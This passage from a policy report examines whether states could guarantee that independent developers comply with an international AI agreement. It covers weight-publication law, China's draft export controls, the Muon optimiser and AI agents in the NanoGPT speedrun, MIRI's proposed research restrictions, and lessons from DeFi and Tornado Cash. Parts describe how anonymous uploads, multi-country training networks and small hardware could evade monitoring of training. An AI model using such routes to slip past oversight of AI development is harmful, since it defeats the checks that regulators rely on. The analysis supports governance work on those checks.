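Other courts can still find the reasoning in *Bernstein* persuasive, but they don't have to follow it, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion later in 1999 when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place.

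It is also uncertain how well the reasoning fits model weights. Nobody writes weights by hand, and a person who reads billions of them learns almost nothing. They resemble object code, the form of a program that only a machine can readily use, and the panel expressly left open whether object code is speech. But researchers study weights to find out how models work, and a university that publishes a model is sharing a scientific result. A court might protect the paper, the training code and the data description more strongly than the weights themselves.

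Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that the question is open but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. Given the faults that the *Bernstein* panel found, these might be narrow grounds for refusal, short deadlines and quick access to a judge. A system with such protections would be more likely to survive a legal challenge, but it would sometimes allow a release that the government wanted to stop.

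A treaty wouldn't remove the difficulty, because in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) the Supreme Court rejected the idea that an international agreement could free the government from constitutional limits. If the United States promised that nobody on its territory would publish weights above a certain capability, an American court could strike down the law implementing that promise. A promise to limit training or register chips is probably safer, because such rules apply to equipment and industrial activity, whatever the developer wants to publish.

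### China's draft controls on open releases

China has no comparable constitutional obstacle, and its government has begun to prepare controls. Reuters reported in July 2026 that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The most restrictive option was to bar public release, according to CNAS (2026), a security think tank in Washington. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the proposal as a possible shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights.

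AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports the ministry as saying that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that open-source exports would have simplified licensing. The export controls would not cover technology already made public through open releases or academic papers. They also would not cover access to a model through an app or website, since the customer doesn't receive the weights.

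Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, gave more detail in a post summarised in Stan (2026), *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. The draft sets three markers for large models: training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, more than two trillion parameters, or capability among the world's top ten. It would also ban exports of models of any size trained on what China calls "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data". The full post, 华尔街见闻's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, adds that licences for open-source releases would be automatic and that companies could in practice export as soon as they had filed.

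Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is above one of these markers, so releasing a similar model would probably require a licence under the final rules. For now, the system seems to allow such releases. Companies have had to register certain transfers since 16 October, and Yuyuan Tantian reported within days that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release their technology openly. According to Raschka, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public on 4 November. Public consultation on the rules closed on 15 November, and it appears that no final version had been published by early December.

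Beijing has good reasons to let companies keep releasing open-weight models. Cheung and Wang argue that open weights let Chinese companies benefit from improvements that foreign developers make, which partly offsets their shortage of chips. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to the published models, and developing countries that adopt the models may also adopt Chinese technical standards. Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the releases have continued, although people have expected a crackdown since DeepSeek's success in January 2025. According to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, several labs have begun to keep their newest weights private for commercial reasons, since they may not be able to afford to train expensive models and give them away.

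Chinese legal scholars have proposed stricter controls. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels. Developers would file paperwork for basic models and undergo a security assessment for frontier ones, while models that bear directly on national security would in principle stay closed. Huang Li would bar the publication of any weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. Cheung and Wang think this tiered approach is gaining support, though it was not yet law in August.

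Even in its mild form, the draft would help China promise that its largest developers would comply with an agreement. Officials would learn from registration who is about to publish a powerful model while they can still prevent it. If China joined an agreement, it could start refusing the licences it now grants almost automatically. The draft would help much less with hobbyists and small labs, which rarely train anything near the numerical markers and can keep using weights that are already public.

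## Academic research and published training methods

People who never train a large model can still weaken a limit on AI. A graduate student whose experiments stay far below any compute threshold could find a way to train models with half the computation and post it online. Everyone who read the post could then do twice as much with the chips they already have. Muon, a training method that came out of an online contest, shows how this can happen.

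### How an online contest produced Muon

Keller Jordan set up the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Contestants publish their code, so each can build on the last record. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The record time fell from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. According to Ecosyste.ms, contestants had also cut the training data from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion by the time the record stood at three minutes.

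Muon, the third record, is an optimiser, the part of the training software that turns measured errors into changes to the weights. The usual optimiser, AdamW, sets the size of each weight's change separately. But the weights in a layer form a grid, and a change to the grid is a mixture of patterns, a few strong and many weak. Muon makes the patterns roughly equal in strength, so that the model also learns from the weak ones. In effect, it applies this formula five times to the strength s of every pattern:

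new s = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

A pattern with a strength of 0.1 ends up at 0.71 and one with a strength of 0.5 at 0.77, so a fivefold difference almost disappears. The computer doesn't need to separate the patterns, because the same calculation on the whole grid changes them all at once. The method takes only a few lines of code.

Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon optimizer*, report that models learned over 30% more from each example, while training steps took less than 3% longer. The speedrun record improved by a factor of 1.35. At the contest's original length, one training run takes:

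6 × (1.24 × 10⁸) × 10¹⁰ ≈ 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

That is less than a thousandth of the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would start to monitor training. Jordan didn't need a journal's approval either. The blogger varunneal quotes him as saying "I only trust speedruns" and doubting that a paper full of good results shows whether an optimiser works.

### From the speedrun to Kimi K2

Methods that help a tiny model often fail in a large one. When Moonshot AI tried the Muon optimiser at a larger scale, it had to add weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, and adjust the size of the updates for different parts of the network. Moonshot reports that, with these modifications, Muon matched the AdamW optimiser using about 52% of the training compute.

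In July 2025, 14 months after the speedrun began, Moonshot presented Kimi K2. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi K2*, describe a model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is 400,000 times the compute used in the speedrun example. The larger run needed another fix, because the scores a model uses to decide which earlier words matter can grow uncontrollably. Moonshot's version, MuonClip, checks the largest score after every step and, if it exceeds a limit, shrinks the weights that produce it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* announcement reports no sudden jumps in error during the whole run.

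If the 52% figure held at that size, AdamW would have needed about 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to produce an equally good model. With the same saving, a developer who used Muon and stopped at a treaty cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would get a model that would have taken 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with AdamW.

Using Muon in a large model was much harder than inventing it. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success partly to luck, because the training software of the time happened to divide the work in a way that suited Muon. Later versions dropped that approach. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) predicts that the formula above will stop working properly in some layers of frontier-sized models unless developers retune it or repeat it more times, although the largest model it studied had only 2.8 billion parameters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that Muon matched or beat AdamW on larger models, with 30 billion and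 72 billion parameters. NVIDIA's software for large-scale training now supports Muon, so the next company will have less work to do than Moonshot did. A government would have had little chance of noticing Muon's invention, but it could have noticed a company preparing to use it on thousands of chips.

Few contest entries have had this much influence. METR classified the records by where their ideas came from. Of the first 20, only Muon used an idea from the contest itself. Ideas taken directly from elsewhere made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas made it another 3.0 times faster, and new inventions only another 1.6 times. A ban on new research would therefore still leave small developers with many published methods they haven't yet tried.

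However, many discoveries require little computing capacity. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. MIRI's proposed chip register starts at twice that capacity, the equivalent of 16 H100s.

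### AI agents enter the speedrun

In 2026 Prime Intellect, the start-up behind INTELLECT-2, tested whether AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, could do this kind of research. The agents wrote code, ran experiments and read the results. The company used a version of the speedrun in which contestants may change little besides the optimiser and its settings, and whoever reaches the target error in the fewest training steps wins.

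In the first test, two agents ran about 10,000 experiments in two weeks. The better one needed 2,930 training steps, compared with the human record of 2,990, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). But both agents relied on methods that human contestants had posted, and staff intervened about 100 times. When the company told the agents to use only new ideas, neither improved on the baseline.

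The second test, in August, was stricter. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models, with no internet access and eight H200 chips for each run. The agents started from 3,290 steps, and by then the best human entry needed only 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 after nearly nine days, closing 82% of the gap. Prime Intellect saw no fundamentally new method in any run. The best models succeeded by experimenting more carefully, for example by retesting ideas that had failed earlier. Results varied a lot between runs of the same model, and the company kept only the most promising run of each, which makes the ranking less certain. It also cautions that methods from such a contest may not work in large models.

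Progress was still rapid. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al., 2025) had found that leading models struggled to reproduce known speedrun improvements even with detailed hints.

Agents can evidently take over much of the tuning, which takes skilled people a lot of time. METR (2026) estimated in July, from interviews with two frequent contestants, that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,400. In METR's own trials, agents were better value than people for at most the first $3,000 of spending, and further spending achieved little. *Athanor* (2026) had agents run a whole project to improve an already trained model, for about $12,000, and found that the clearest limit was the variety of the agents' ideas. So one skilled person with agents can probably do work that used to take several, while new ideas still come mainly from people. People may not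 remain the main source of ideas, since these findings describe the models of mid-2026.

### MIRI's case for restricting research

MIRI argues that capability depends on methods as well as compute, so models trained under a fixed cap would improve every year and states would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capability steady. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assume, a register with a threshold of 16 H100s would have to lower it to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Eventually an ordinary home computer would be enough to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try, so they conclude that states have to restrict research on training methods.

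They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind most language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress at once. Steady improvement would give states time to adjust the treaty, but a jump might not. An approach unlike today's neural networks might need far less compute than even transformers do.

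The argument is strongest for a halt lasting decades, which is what MIRI wants. States planning a two-year pause could set the threshold low at the start and leave research alone. The argument also assumes that methods would improve as fast under a cap as before. But researchers need large runs to find out which ideas work at scale, as Scher notes, so a cap on training would probably slow research even without a ban, though nobody knows by how much.

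The draft treaty would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on decentralised training that could escape monitoring, and on faster AI chips. An international office would sort this work into "controlled" research, which states must monitor, and "banned" research, which they must prevent. States would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. DiLoCo and its successors would probably fall under these rules, since they let developers train outside large data centres. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

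Scher and colleagues think states could enforce restrictions on AI research because few people can advance the frontier. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that thousands or tens of thousands of people have relevant skills. Under their proposal, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, and those people's home governments could supervise the interviews. The officials would also track where such people work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would get protection and, if necessary, asylum. Scher has since listed 28 possible measures, including reviewing papers before publication and running sting operations. He guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

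The estimate of 5,000 comes largely from lists of contributors to company models, so it could easily miss people like the speedrun's contestants. Scher does consider "rogue academics and less-resourced researchers", but expects them to progress slowly unless they find an entirely new approach. Muon fits neither case, because outsiders supplied a cheap improvement and a company with the necessary chips scaled it up. A broader count would soon include too many people to interview. Scher and colleagues put attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000 and the number of Hugging Face users at eight million.

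### Academic freedom and the boundary of forbidden research

A ban on publishing training methods would restrict academic freedom more directly than a cap on large training runs, which few academics could afford anyway. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposal could help authoritarian governments, but argue that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. Scher also warns that officials could use some of the checks for political repression or for suppressing legitimate research.

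MIRI relies partly on nuclear precedents. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an account of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule was constitutional. Biologists set a gentler precedent at the 1975 Asilomar conference, where they agreed to voluntary guidelines that ruled out the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. AI researchers might do the same if they agreed on the danger, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that experts differ widely about it.

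Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin with funding and publication, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. This would probably work well in universities, where the state often pays for the research, but it would work less well on hobbyists who post under false names and buy their own chips.

Defining the forbidden research may be harder than finding the people who do it. The draft covers methods that would "dramatically reduce" the compute needed for highly capable AI. In 2024 Muon had produced a gain of about a third on a tiny language model, and officials would have had to guess that it would later help train a model with a trillion parameters. Muon also speeds up other kinds of AI, and Jordan and colleagues used it to cut the record for training a small image classifier on one chip from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds. A hospital laboratory could have discovered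 the method during research that the treaty allows.

MIRI would let the international office revise the boundary as knowledge changes and would provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. That would help an honest researcher who had doubts about a result. It wouldn't help officials much with the original judgement because, as Scher accepts, it is inherently difficult to predict what research will lead to. A narrow rule would have allowed Muon, while a rule broad enough to restrict it would also cover much of the ordinary work on training neural networks.

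### Research abroad and research by machines

Researchers in countries outside the agreement could keep making discoveries, and researchers from member states might move there to do the same. MIRI accepts that even a few such moves could matter, because few people have the skills. Its draft therefore forbids citizens of member states to assist banned research anywhere, at the risk of arrest. Members would also pay former AI developers to do safer work, much as a centre founded in 1994 employed Soviet nuclear scientists on peaceful projects. MIRI expects a country with few chips would need many years of research to make up for the shortage.

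This reply deals better with foreign governments than with foreign publications, because someone in a member state could read about a new method published abroad the day it appeared online. MIRI wants inspectors to check that larger training runs use only approved methods, so they could refuse to allow the new method on registered chips, but they couldn't keep it off machines too small to register.

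AI systems that do research would weaken the argument from small numbers, because anyone with enough chips could run many copies of a skilled researcher. Scher thinks this could make enforcement harder, because copies of a model are harder to detect than human experts, or easier, because monitoring software raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. He suggests having cloud companies screen what their models are working on, and preventing the training or spread of models that can do AI research.

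It is already too late to stop the spread of some AI models that can improve training methods. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports that Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, closed 52% of the gap to the human record in an August test. Hardware is an obstacle for now, because holding K3's weights in memory takes more H100s than MIRI's register would let anyone keep undeclared, and the speedrun needs eight more. A smaller open-weight model with the same skill would remove that obstacle.

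## Whether a state can guarantee its developers' compliance

A government that signs an AI agreement can make one of two promises about the people in its territory. A guarantee of result is a promise that nobody there will do what the agreement prohibits. A guarantee of conduct is a promise to make specified efforts to prevent, detect and punish violations. If a student in Lyon trains a prohibited model, France has broken a guarantee of result, however hard its officials tried to stop her, but it has kept a guarantee of conduct if it passed the necessary law, paid for the inspectors and prosecuted her.

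International courts already draw this distinction. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised on what a state owes when it sponsors a company to explore the deep seabed. The treaty requires the state to "ensure" that the company obeys the rules. The Chamber concluded that the state doesn't have to succeed in every case, but must use adequate means and do its utmost, with a stricter standard for riskier activities. MIRI's draft, under which states may not "permit" forbidden training, could lead to the same dispute, so it would help to specify whether states must prevent all such training or do their utmost to prevent it.

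### What makes each promise credible

A guarantee of result is easy to judge, because a single violation breaks it. To believe it, a rival has to believe that the state controls everyone who could commit one. Suppose n developers are able to break a rule, each has a probability p of doing so in a given year despite the state's efforts, and they act independently. Then:

probability that nobody breaks the rule = (1 − p)ⁿ

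If each developer has an independent one in a thousand chance of violating the agreement in a given year, a state with 20 developers has a 98% chance of a year without a violation. With 1,000 developers the chance is 37%, and with 10,000 it is about one in 22,000. The one in a thousand is invented, but for any fixed probability the chance of full compliance falls in the same way as the number of developers grows. A government could therefore give a believable guarantee that nobody will train a model above 10²⁴ FLOP, since few people can attempt it, but a guarantee that nobody will fine-tune a model in a forbidden way would be worthless.

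A state can keep a guarantee of conduct even when a developer violates the agreement, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of developers grows. A rival can also check much of the state's conduct directly by reading the statute, counting the inspectors and following the prosecutions. But a government can do everything it promised and still fail to prevent violations, or it can make only a token effort. The promise is more credible if the agreement specifies the efforts in detail, if they require the government to give something up, and if they include telling the other parties about any violations the government finds. A government that has prosecuted a prominent laboratory in its own country has given better evidence of its commitment than one that has only passed a law.

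### Governments that mean to comply and can't

A government may break either promise without intending to. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) calls this involuntary defection, and discusses it in the context of leaders who bargain with foreign governments while having to win support at home. At the 1978 Bonn economic summit, for example, President Carter promised to let American oil prices rise to world levels, although many in Congress opposed this. He began lifting price controls the next year, but the other leaders at Bonn could not have been sure that he would succeed. Such a promise may not be credible even when the leader is sincere and has a reputation to protect.

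Putnam wrote mostly about agreements that fail because a legislature or some powerful group refuses to accept them. Independent developers could make an agreement fail later, after the government has ratified it and passed the necessary laws. The effect on a rival state is much the same. It sees a forbidden model appear and has to decide whether the other government cheated, ignored the violation or didn't know about it.

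Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued that states mostly try to keep their treaties, and that when they don't, the cause is often unclear wording, changed circumstances or a lack of capacity rather than a decision to cheat. Lack of capacity matters most for treaties whose real purpose is to change what private people do. Enforcing a law is harder than passing one because it takes technical judgement, competent officials and money, and even rich countries can't be confident that their regulations will work. Chayes and Chayes therefore preferred openness, help and negotiation to punishment, and thought most treaties need only an acceptable level of compliance.

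In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states may comply with most treaties because those treaties ask them to do only slightly more than they would have done anyway. A "deep" agreement, which requires a large change in behaviour, also creates a large reward for cheating, so it needs penalties big enough to outweigh that reward. If they are right, the success of undemanding treaties does not show that a demanding one will work without enforcement.

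A halt to frontier training would be a very deep agreement for the United States and China, so the reply applies fully to their own projects and their largest companies, but less clearly to hobbyists. A penalty can't make a government stop someone it has no means of finding, though the threat of one gives it a reason to develop those means. But a government that expects to be forgiven for lacking that capacity may prefer not to build it. An agreement could address both problems by penalising states that neglect specified tasks, such as keeping a chip register or answering requests for information, and helping states that do those tasks but still miss someone.

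### The sceptical argument

Someone who thinks that independent developers make an AI agreement unworkable could argue as follows:

1. To guarantee a result, a state must be able to learn of a forbidden project, identify the people responsible, reach them and stop them in time.
2. For some developers, at least one of these conditions fails in every state.
3. So no state can guarantee results for all developers.
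4. An agreement needs such a guarantee.
5. So the agreement will fail.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The easiest objection to the first premise is that a state doesn't have to find people who are unable to break the rule. One H100 running at half its peak speed would need 64 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a government can safely promise, without knowing who owns one, that nobody with a single H100 will cross that threshold this year. Chip controls extend this assurance to everyone who can't get enough hardware. The threat of prison also deters many people who could break the rule.

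This objection holds mainly for caps on training compute. People need almost no equipment to break a rule against publishing certain weights or research findings. Even for caps on compute, the assurance weakens as training methods improve. If training efficiency triples each year, then in about two years eight H100s running for a year could produce a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today. A state could keep its promise to cap training compute and still fail to keep such models out of private hands.

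### Four hard cases

Whether a state can stop a project in time depends on how long the project takes. It succeeds only if:

time to learn + time to identify + time to reach < compute needed / computing speed

Officials had about nine weeks to act during Marin's largest training run. They would have had 80 minutes while the hobbyist in the earlier example fine-tuned a Marin model on eight rented H100s. The table applies all four conditions to different kinds of developers.

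| | Learn of the project | Identify those responsible | Reach them | Stop them in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University lab on a national supercomputer | Yes, from its application to use the machine | Yes | Yes | Yes for a long training run, doubtful for a short job |
| Hobbyist at home | Rarely before publication | Usually, once officials look | Yes, if the hobbyist lives in the country | Rarely |
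| Anonymous uploader | Only when the file appears | Sometimes, after a long investigation | Only if the uploader's home state helps | No |
| Network with machines in many countries | Yes, if it recruits in public | The founders, but only some contributors | Each state can reach some of them | Yes, while the run depends on a central service |

The university lab comes close to satisfying every condition. At the speed Simpson reported for JUPITER, 384 of its chips would take about four months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. They would pass 10²² FLOP, where MIRI's draft starts to require approval, in about 28 hours. A committee that met monthly would probably not catch this in time, but the supercomputing centre could set a limit in its job-scheduling software. Since the state owns the machine, a rival would be unlikely to accept a claim that the defection was involuntary. The remaining gap is after training,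 when a student could copy the finished weights and upload them from home in an afternoon.

With the hobbyist, the difficulty is almost entirely in finding out about the work, since the police can visit a house once they have a reason to. Fine-tuning the same Marin model on a single H100 would take about 11 hours, so the hobbyist could start in the evening and publish the next morning. To learn of the work beforehand, a government would have to monitor what people do on their own computers, which MIRI itself opposes. A country that leaves its citizens some privacy therefore could not keep a guarantee of result about fine-tuning.

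The anonymous uploader is a bigger problem for the state, because officials learn about the model when everybody else does. The site that hosts the file may have a record of the connection, but the uploader can route it through computers in several countries. Investigators sometimes identify people who hide this way. In September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran Bitcoin Fog, a service that hid the origin of cryptocurrency. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the judges found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough. But Bitcoin Fog had operated for about ten years before his arrest in 2021. An investigation that long can end in punishment and may deter others, but copies of a published model would have been circulating since the first day.

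Anonymous uploads cause a further problem for a guarantee of result, because nobody can tell which state has broken its promise without knowing where the uploader lives. Every government can truthfully say that it has no evidence against its own residents, so its rivals can't use that statement to judge whether it has kept its promise.

When a network has machines in many countries, it is unclear what each state is responsible for. Suppose participants in 20 countries contribute equally to a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Each country's share is 5 × 10²² FLOP, a twentieth of the cap, so each government could claim that no prohibited run took place on its territory. An agreement would have to count the whole run and make every state responsible for cutting off its own part. Even then, a state could keep its promise by disconnecting all of its residents, and the project would continue unless it depended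 on a service located in that state. The runs by Covenant and Pluralis did depend on such a service.

The best objection to the claim that some developers are out of reach "in every state" is that governments could reach them by cooperating. A developer usually escapes different governments for different reasons. For example, his home government could arrest him but hasn't heard of him, while a foreign intelligence service knows about him but can't arrest him. An agreement that obliged them to share information and act on requests would let the home government arrest him. The sceptic's claim would hold under such an agreement only if governments couldn't stop some projects even by working together.

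### What regulators learned from decentralised finance

Financial regulators have been looking for the people behind decentralised networks longer than AI regulators have. In decentralised finance, or DeFi, people trade, lend and borrow through smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out transactions automatically. Many DeFi projects say that nobody controls them and that there is therefore nobody to regulate.

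The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Under its *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026), the standards apply to anyone with "control or sufficient influence" over a project, even if it is advertised as decentralised. The software is exempt. Signs of control include the power to change or pause the program, set its fees, choose who may take part, or run the website most people use to access it. Regulators can also look at who receives the profits and who holds the votes. In some projects, fewer than 1% of the accounts could have most of the voting power.

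By this test, the AI networks of 2026 had controllers. Pluralis decided who could join its run, the Covenant team changed the training schedule partway through, and three people held the keys to Bittensor's upgrades. A treaty that adopted this test would make these people answerable for the whole run, and their home states could then regulate the run through them.

FATF divides projects into those with known controllers, those whose controllers exist but can't readily be identified, and those that nobody controls. Its standards cover the first two kinds, but if a reasonable search finds no controller, regulators may have to treat the project as if nobody controlled it. They then turn to the companies around it, such as exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, which must identify their customers, and issuers of some digital currencies, which can freeze users' holdings. For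 an AI network, the equivalents would be cloud companies, sites that host files and exchanges that trade the network's token.

States have a poor record so far on regulating DeFi. Five years after FATF published its guidance on DeFi, 26 of the 142 jurisdictions that answered its survey had assessed the risks, and 132 had identified no project in their territory that FATF's standards covered. Four had introduced licensing or registration rules, and only two had licensed or registered anyone. Only one reported taking enforcement action, according to 21 Analytics.

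These figures fit Chayes and Chayes's explanation at least as well as the sceptical view that states can't do the job, since FATF blames a shortage of technical skill and uncertainty about which country a project belongs to, among other things. Most of the jurisdictions had not even assessed the risk, so their failure to find anyone is weak evidence of what a determined search would achieve. But it does show that governments can endorse a standard and then do almost nothing about it for years. A rival relying on their promises of conduct would therefore need to check what they do as well as what laws they pass.

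American regulators went further than most in the case of Ooki DAO. A company called bZeroX handed its trading software to a DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, whose members vote on decisions with tokens. The founders told their community that the change would help them avoid regulation, but they kept enough tokens to remain in charge. In June 2023 a federal judge ruled that the DAO was a "person" under the law and ordered it to pay more than $643,000. Nobody defended the DAO in court, so the ruling was a default judgment, which carries little weight as a precedent, as FATF points out. It does show that a court can treat a network as a defendant, although an order to stop is of limited use if no member obeys it.

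### Software that nobody can alter

The strongest evidence for the sceptic is Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A user deposits a fixed amount into a pool shared with many others, receives a secret code, and later uses the code to withdraw the same amount to a different account. An observer can see the deposits and withdrawals but can't easily match them. The developers published the first contracts in 2019 and could change the pools until 2020, when they permanently gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants.

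In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six users sued. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Tornado Cash's unalterable smart contracts were not "property" under the sanctions law, because nobody could own them or keep anyone else from using them. The Treasury therefore had no power to block them. The judges added that Congress might choose to update the law, which dates from 1977.

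The ruling is legally narrow. It binds only the courts of one region and left in place the sanctions on contracts that somebody could still change, according to Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2024), a law firm's newsletter. The Treasury lifted all of the Tornado Cash sanctions in March 2025 anyway, as Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* reports. More important for an AI agreement, the Fifth Circuit noted that the contracts had kept running throughout the sanctions and that the hackers could still withdraw their money. A new statute could have made the sanctions lawful without making them better at stopping the software.

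No group of governments can easily switch off smart contracts like the Tornado Cash pools, which are short programs that Ethereum's computers run as a small part of their ordinary work. But a training run needs expensive machines for weeks, and somebody has to choose the data and deal with failures, as the Covenant team did. A training network can't give up control in a ceremony while it still needs people to make those decisions. Published weights are much more like the Tornado Cash pools, since nobody can recall them.

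The case also suggests that a ban can make software less useful even if it can't stop the software from running. The pools hide people well only when many people use them at once, so scaring away law-abiding users also makes the service worse for criminals. A training network is similarly vulnerable because it needs many paying or paid participants, but a downloaded model works equally well with a single user.

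### The prosecution of Roman Storm

In August 2023, American prosecutors also charged two of the founders who wrote the software, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, who is Russian. The Dutch authorities had already arrested a third founder, Alexey Pertsev. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Storm of a money-transmitting offence but couldn't agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and evading sanctions.

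The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that Judge Katherine Polk Failla has set 26 April 2027 for a second trial on the two undecided charges, which carry up to 40 years in prison. Storm asked for an acquittal in September 2025, and the judge had not ruled on his request by late August 2026. He had also not yet been sentenced for the offence of which the jury convicted him, which carries up to five years, according to the DeFi Education Fund, a lobby group that supports him.

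This is fairly good evidence for a guarantee of conduct. Two states identified founders of a supposedly ownerless project, arrested them and brought charges, and other programmers will have noticed. But the case is close to useless as evidence for a guarantee of result, because the developers gave up control of the pools in 2020, three years before the charges and at least seven before the case can end. A government that wanted to stop the software had to act while the developers could still change it.

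Storm's case also shows how domestic opposition could stop a state from keeping a promise to punish developers. His supporters argue that a conviction would let the government prosecute any programmer whose code somebody else misuses. In February 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill to protect developers from such prosecutions, Crypto Valley Journal reports. A law like that could lead to what Putnam calls involuntary defection, by preventing a president from carrying out a treaty commitment to prosecute people who publish forbidden software.

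### Whether an agreement needs a guarantee that covers everyone

No state can guarantee that every developer will comply with every rule, as published weights and anonymous uploads show. But the sceptic's argument also assumes that an agreement requires such a guarantee, and this assumption is its weakest part.

Governments have made agreements without being able to guarantee that private people would comply. In March 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas it had made itself, on the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people. Japan was a rich and orderly country, yet its police had not stopped the sect from building a chemical weapons plant. Two years later the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. It requires each member to forbid private people to make chemical weapons and to pass criminal laws against it. No member could be certain that its laws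 would catch another group like Aum Shinrikyo. They joined because it was better for states to give up their own arsenals and search for private ones than to do neither.

The guarantee a rival needs also depends on what it fears. If China mainly worries that the United States will use a halt to get ahead, a hobbyist in Ohio who fine-tunes a forbidden model hardly matters, because the model gives the US government no advantage. A government project disguised as a private one would matter, and verification would have to detect it. If each side's main concern is falling behind, it could accept a guarantee of result for the other's large developers and a guarantee of conduct for everyone else.

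Even MIRI, which wants one of the strictest agreements anyone has proposed, doesn't ask for complete coverage of developers, though it does want to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country or company would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their draft still exempts small training runs. In countries that stay outside the agreement, they aim to suppress AI development enough that it poses no threat, rather than to prevent all of it.

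Compliance is also easier to secure when activity is concentrated. FATF (2026) estimates that the 20 largest DeFi protocols account for more than 70% of all DeFi activity, and advises regulators to start with those. Relatively few developers carry out large-scale AI training, too. A state that monitored only the few able to train at 10²⁴ FLOP would cover almost all the training that a cap at that level is meant to prevent, even though it would leave out nearly all hobbyists.

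The sceptic's best reply is that AI may not allow this kind of tolerance. A money launderer who escapes does limited damage, and Aum Shinrikyo's attacks, though terrible, did limited damage too. MIRI believes that a single superintelligent system outside human control could kill everyone. If so, one violation would be too many, and a 98% chance of avoiding one each year would leave only about a two-in-three chance of avoiding one over 20 years.

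This reply depends on the claim that an independent developer could build such a system. The developers whom no state can guarantee are mostly those with the least hardware, and a hobbyist who violates the agreement with one graphics card does not create a one-in-fifty chance of superintelligence. As long as dangerous capability takes thousands of chips running for months, governments can find the developers who could reach it. This would change if methods improved so much that a few unregistered chips were enough, or if a company published weights that needed only cheap further training to become dangerous. In either case, an independent developer could build such a system, and a guarantee of conduct would be too weak for the danger. States that want to rely on such a guarantee therefore have to reach agreement before that point, and the agreement would have to cover large companies' releases.

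## Which developers an agreement should cover

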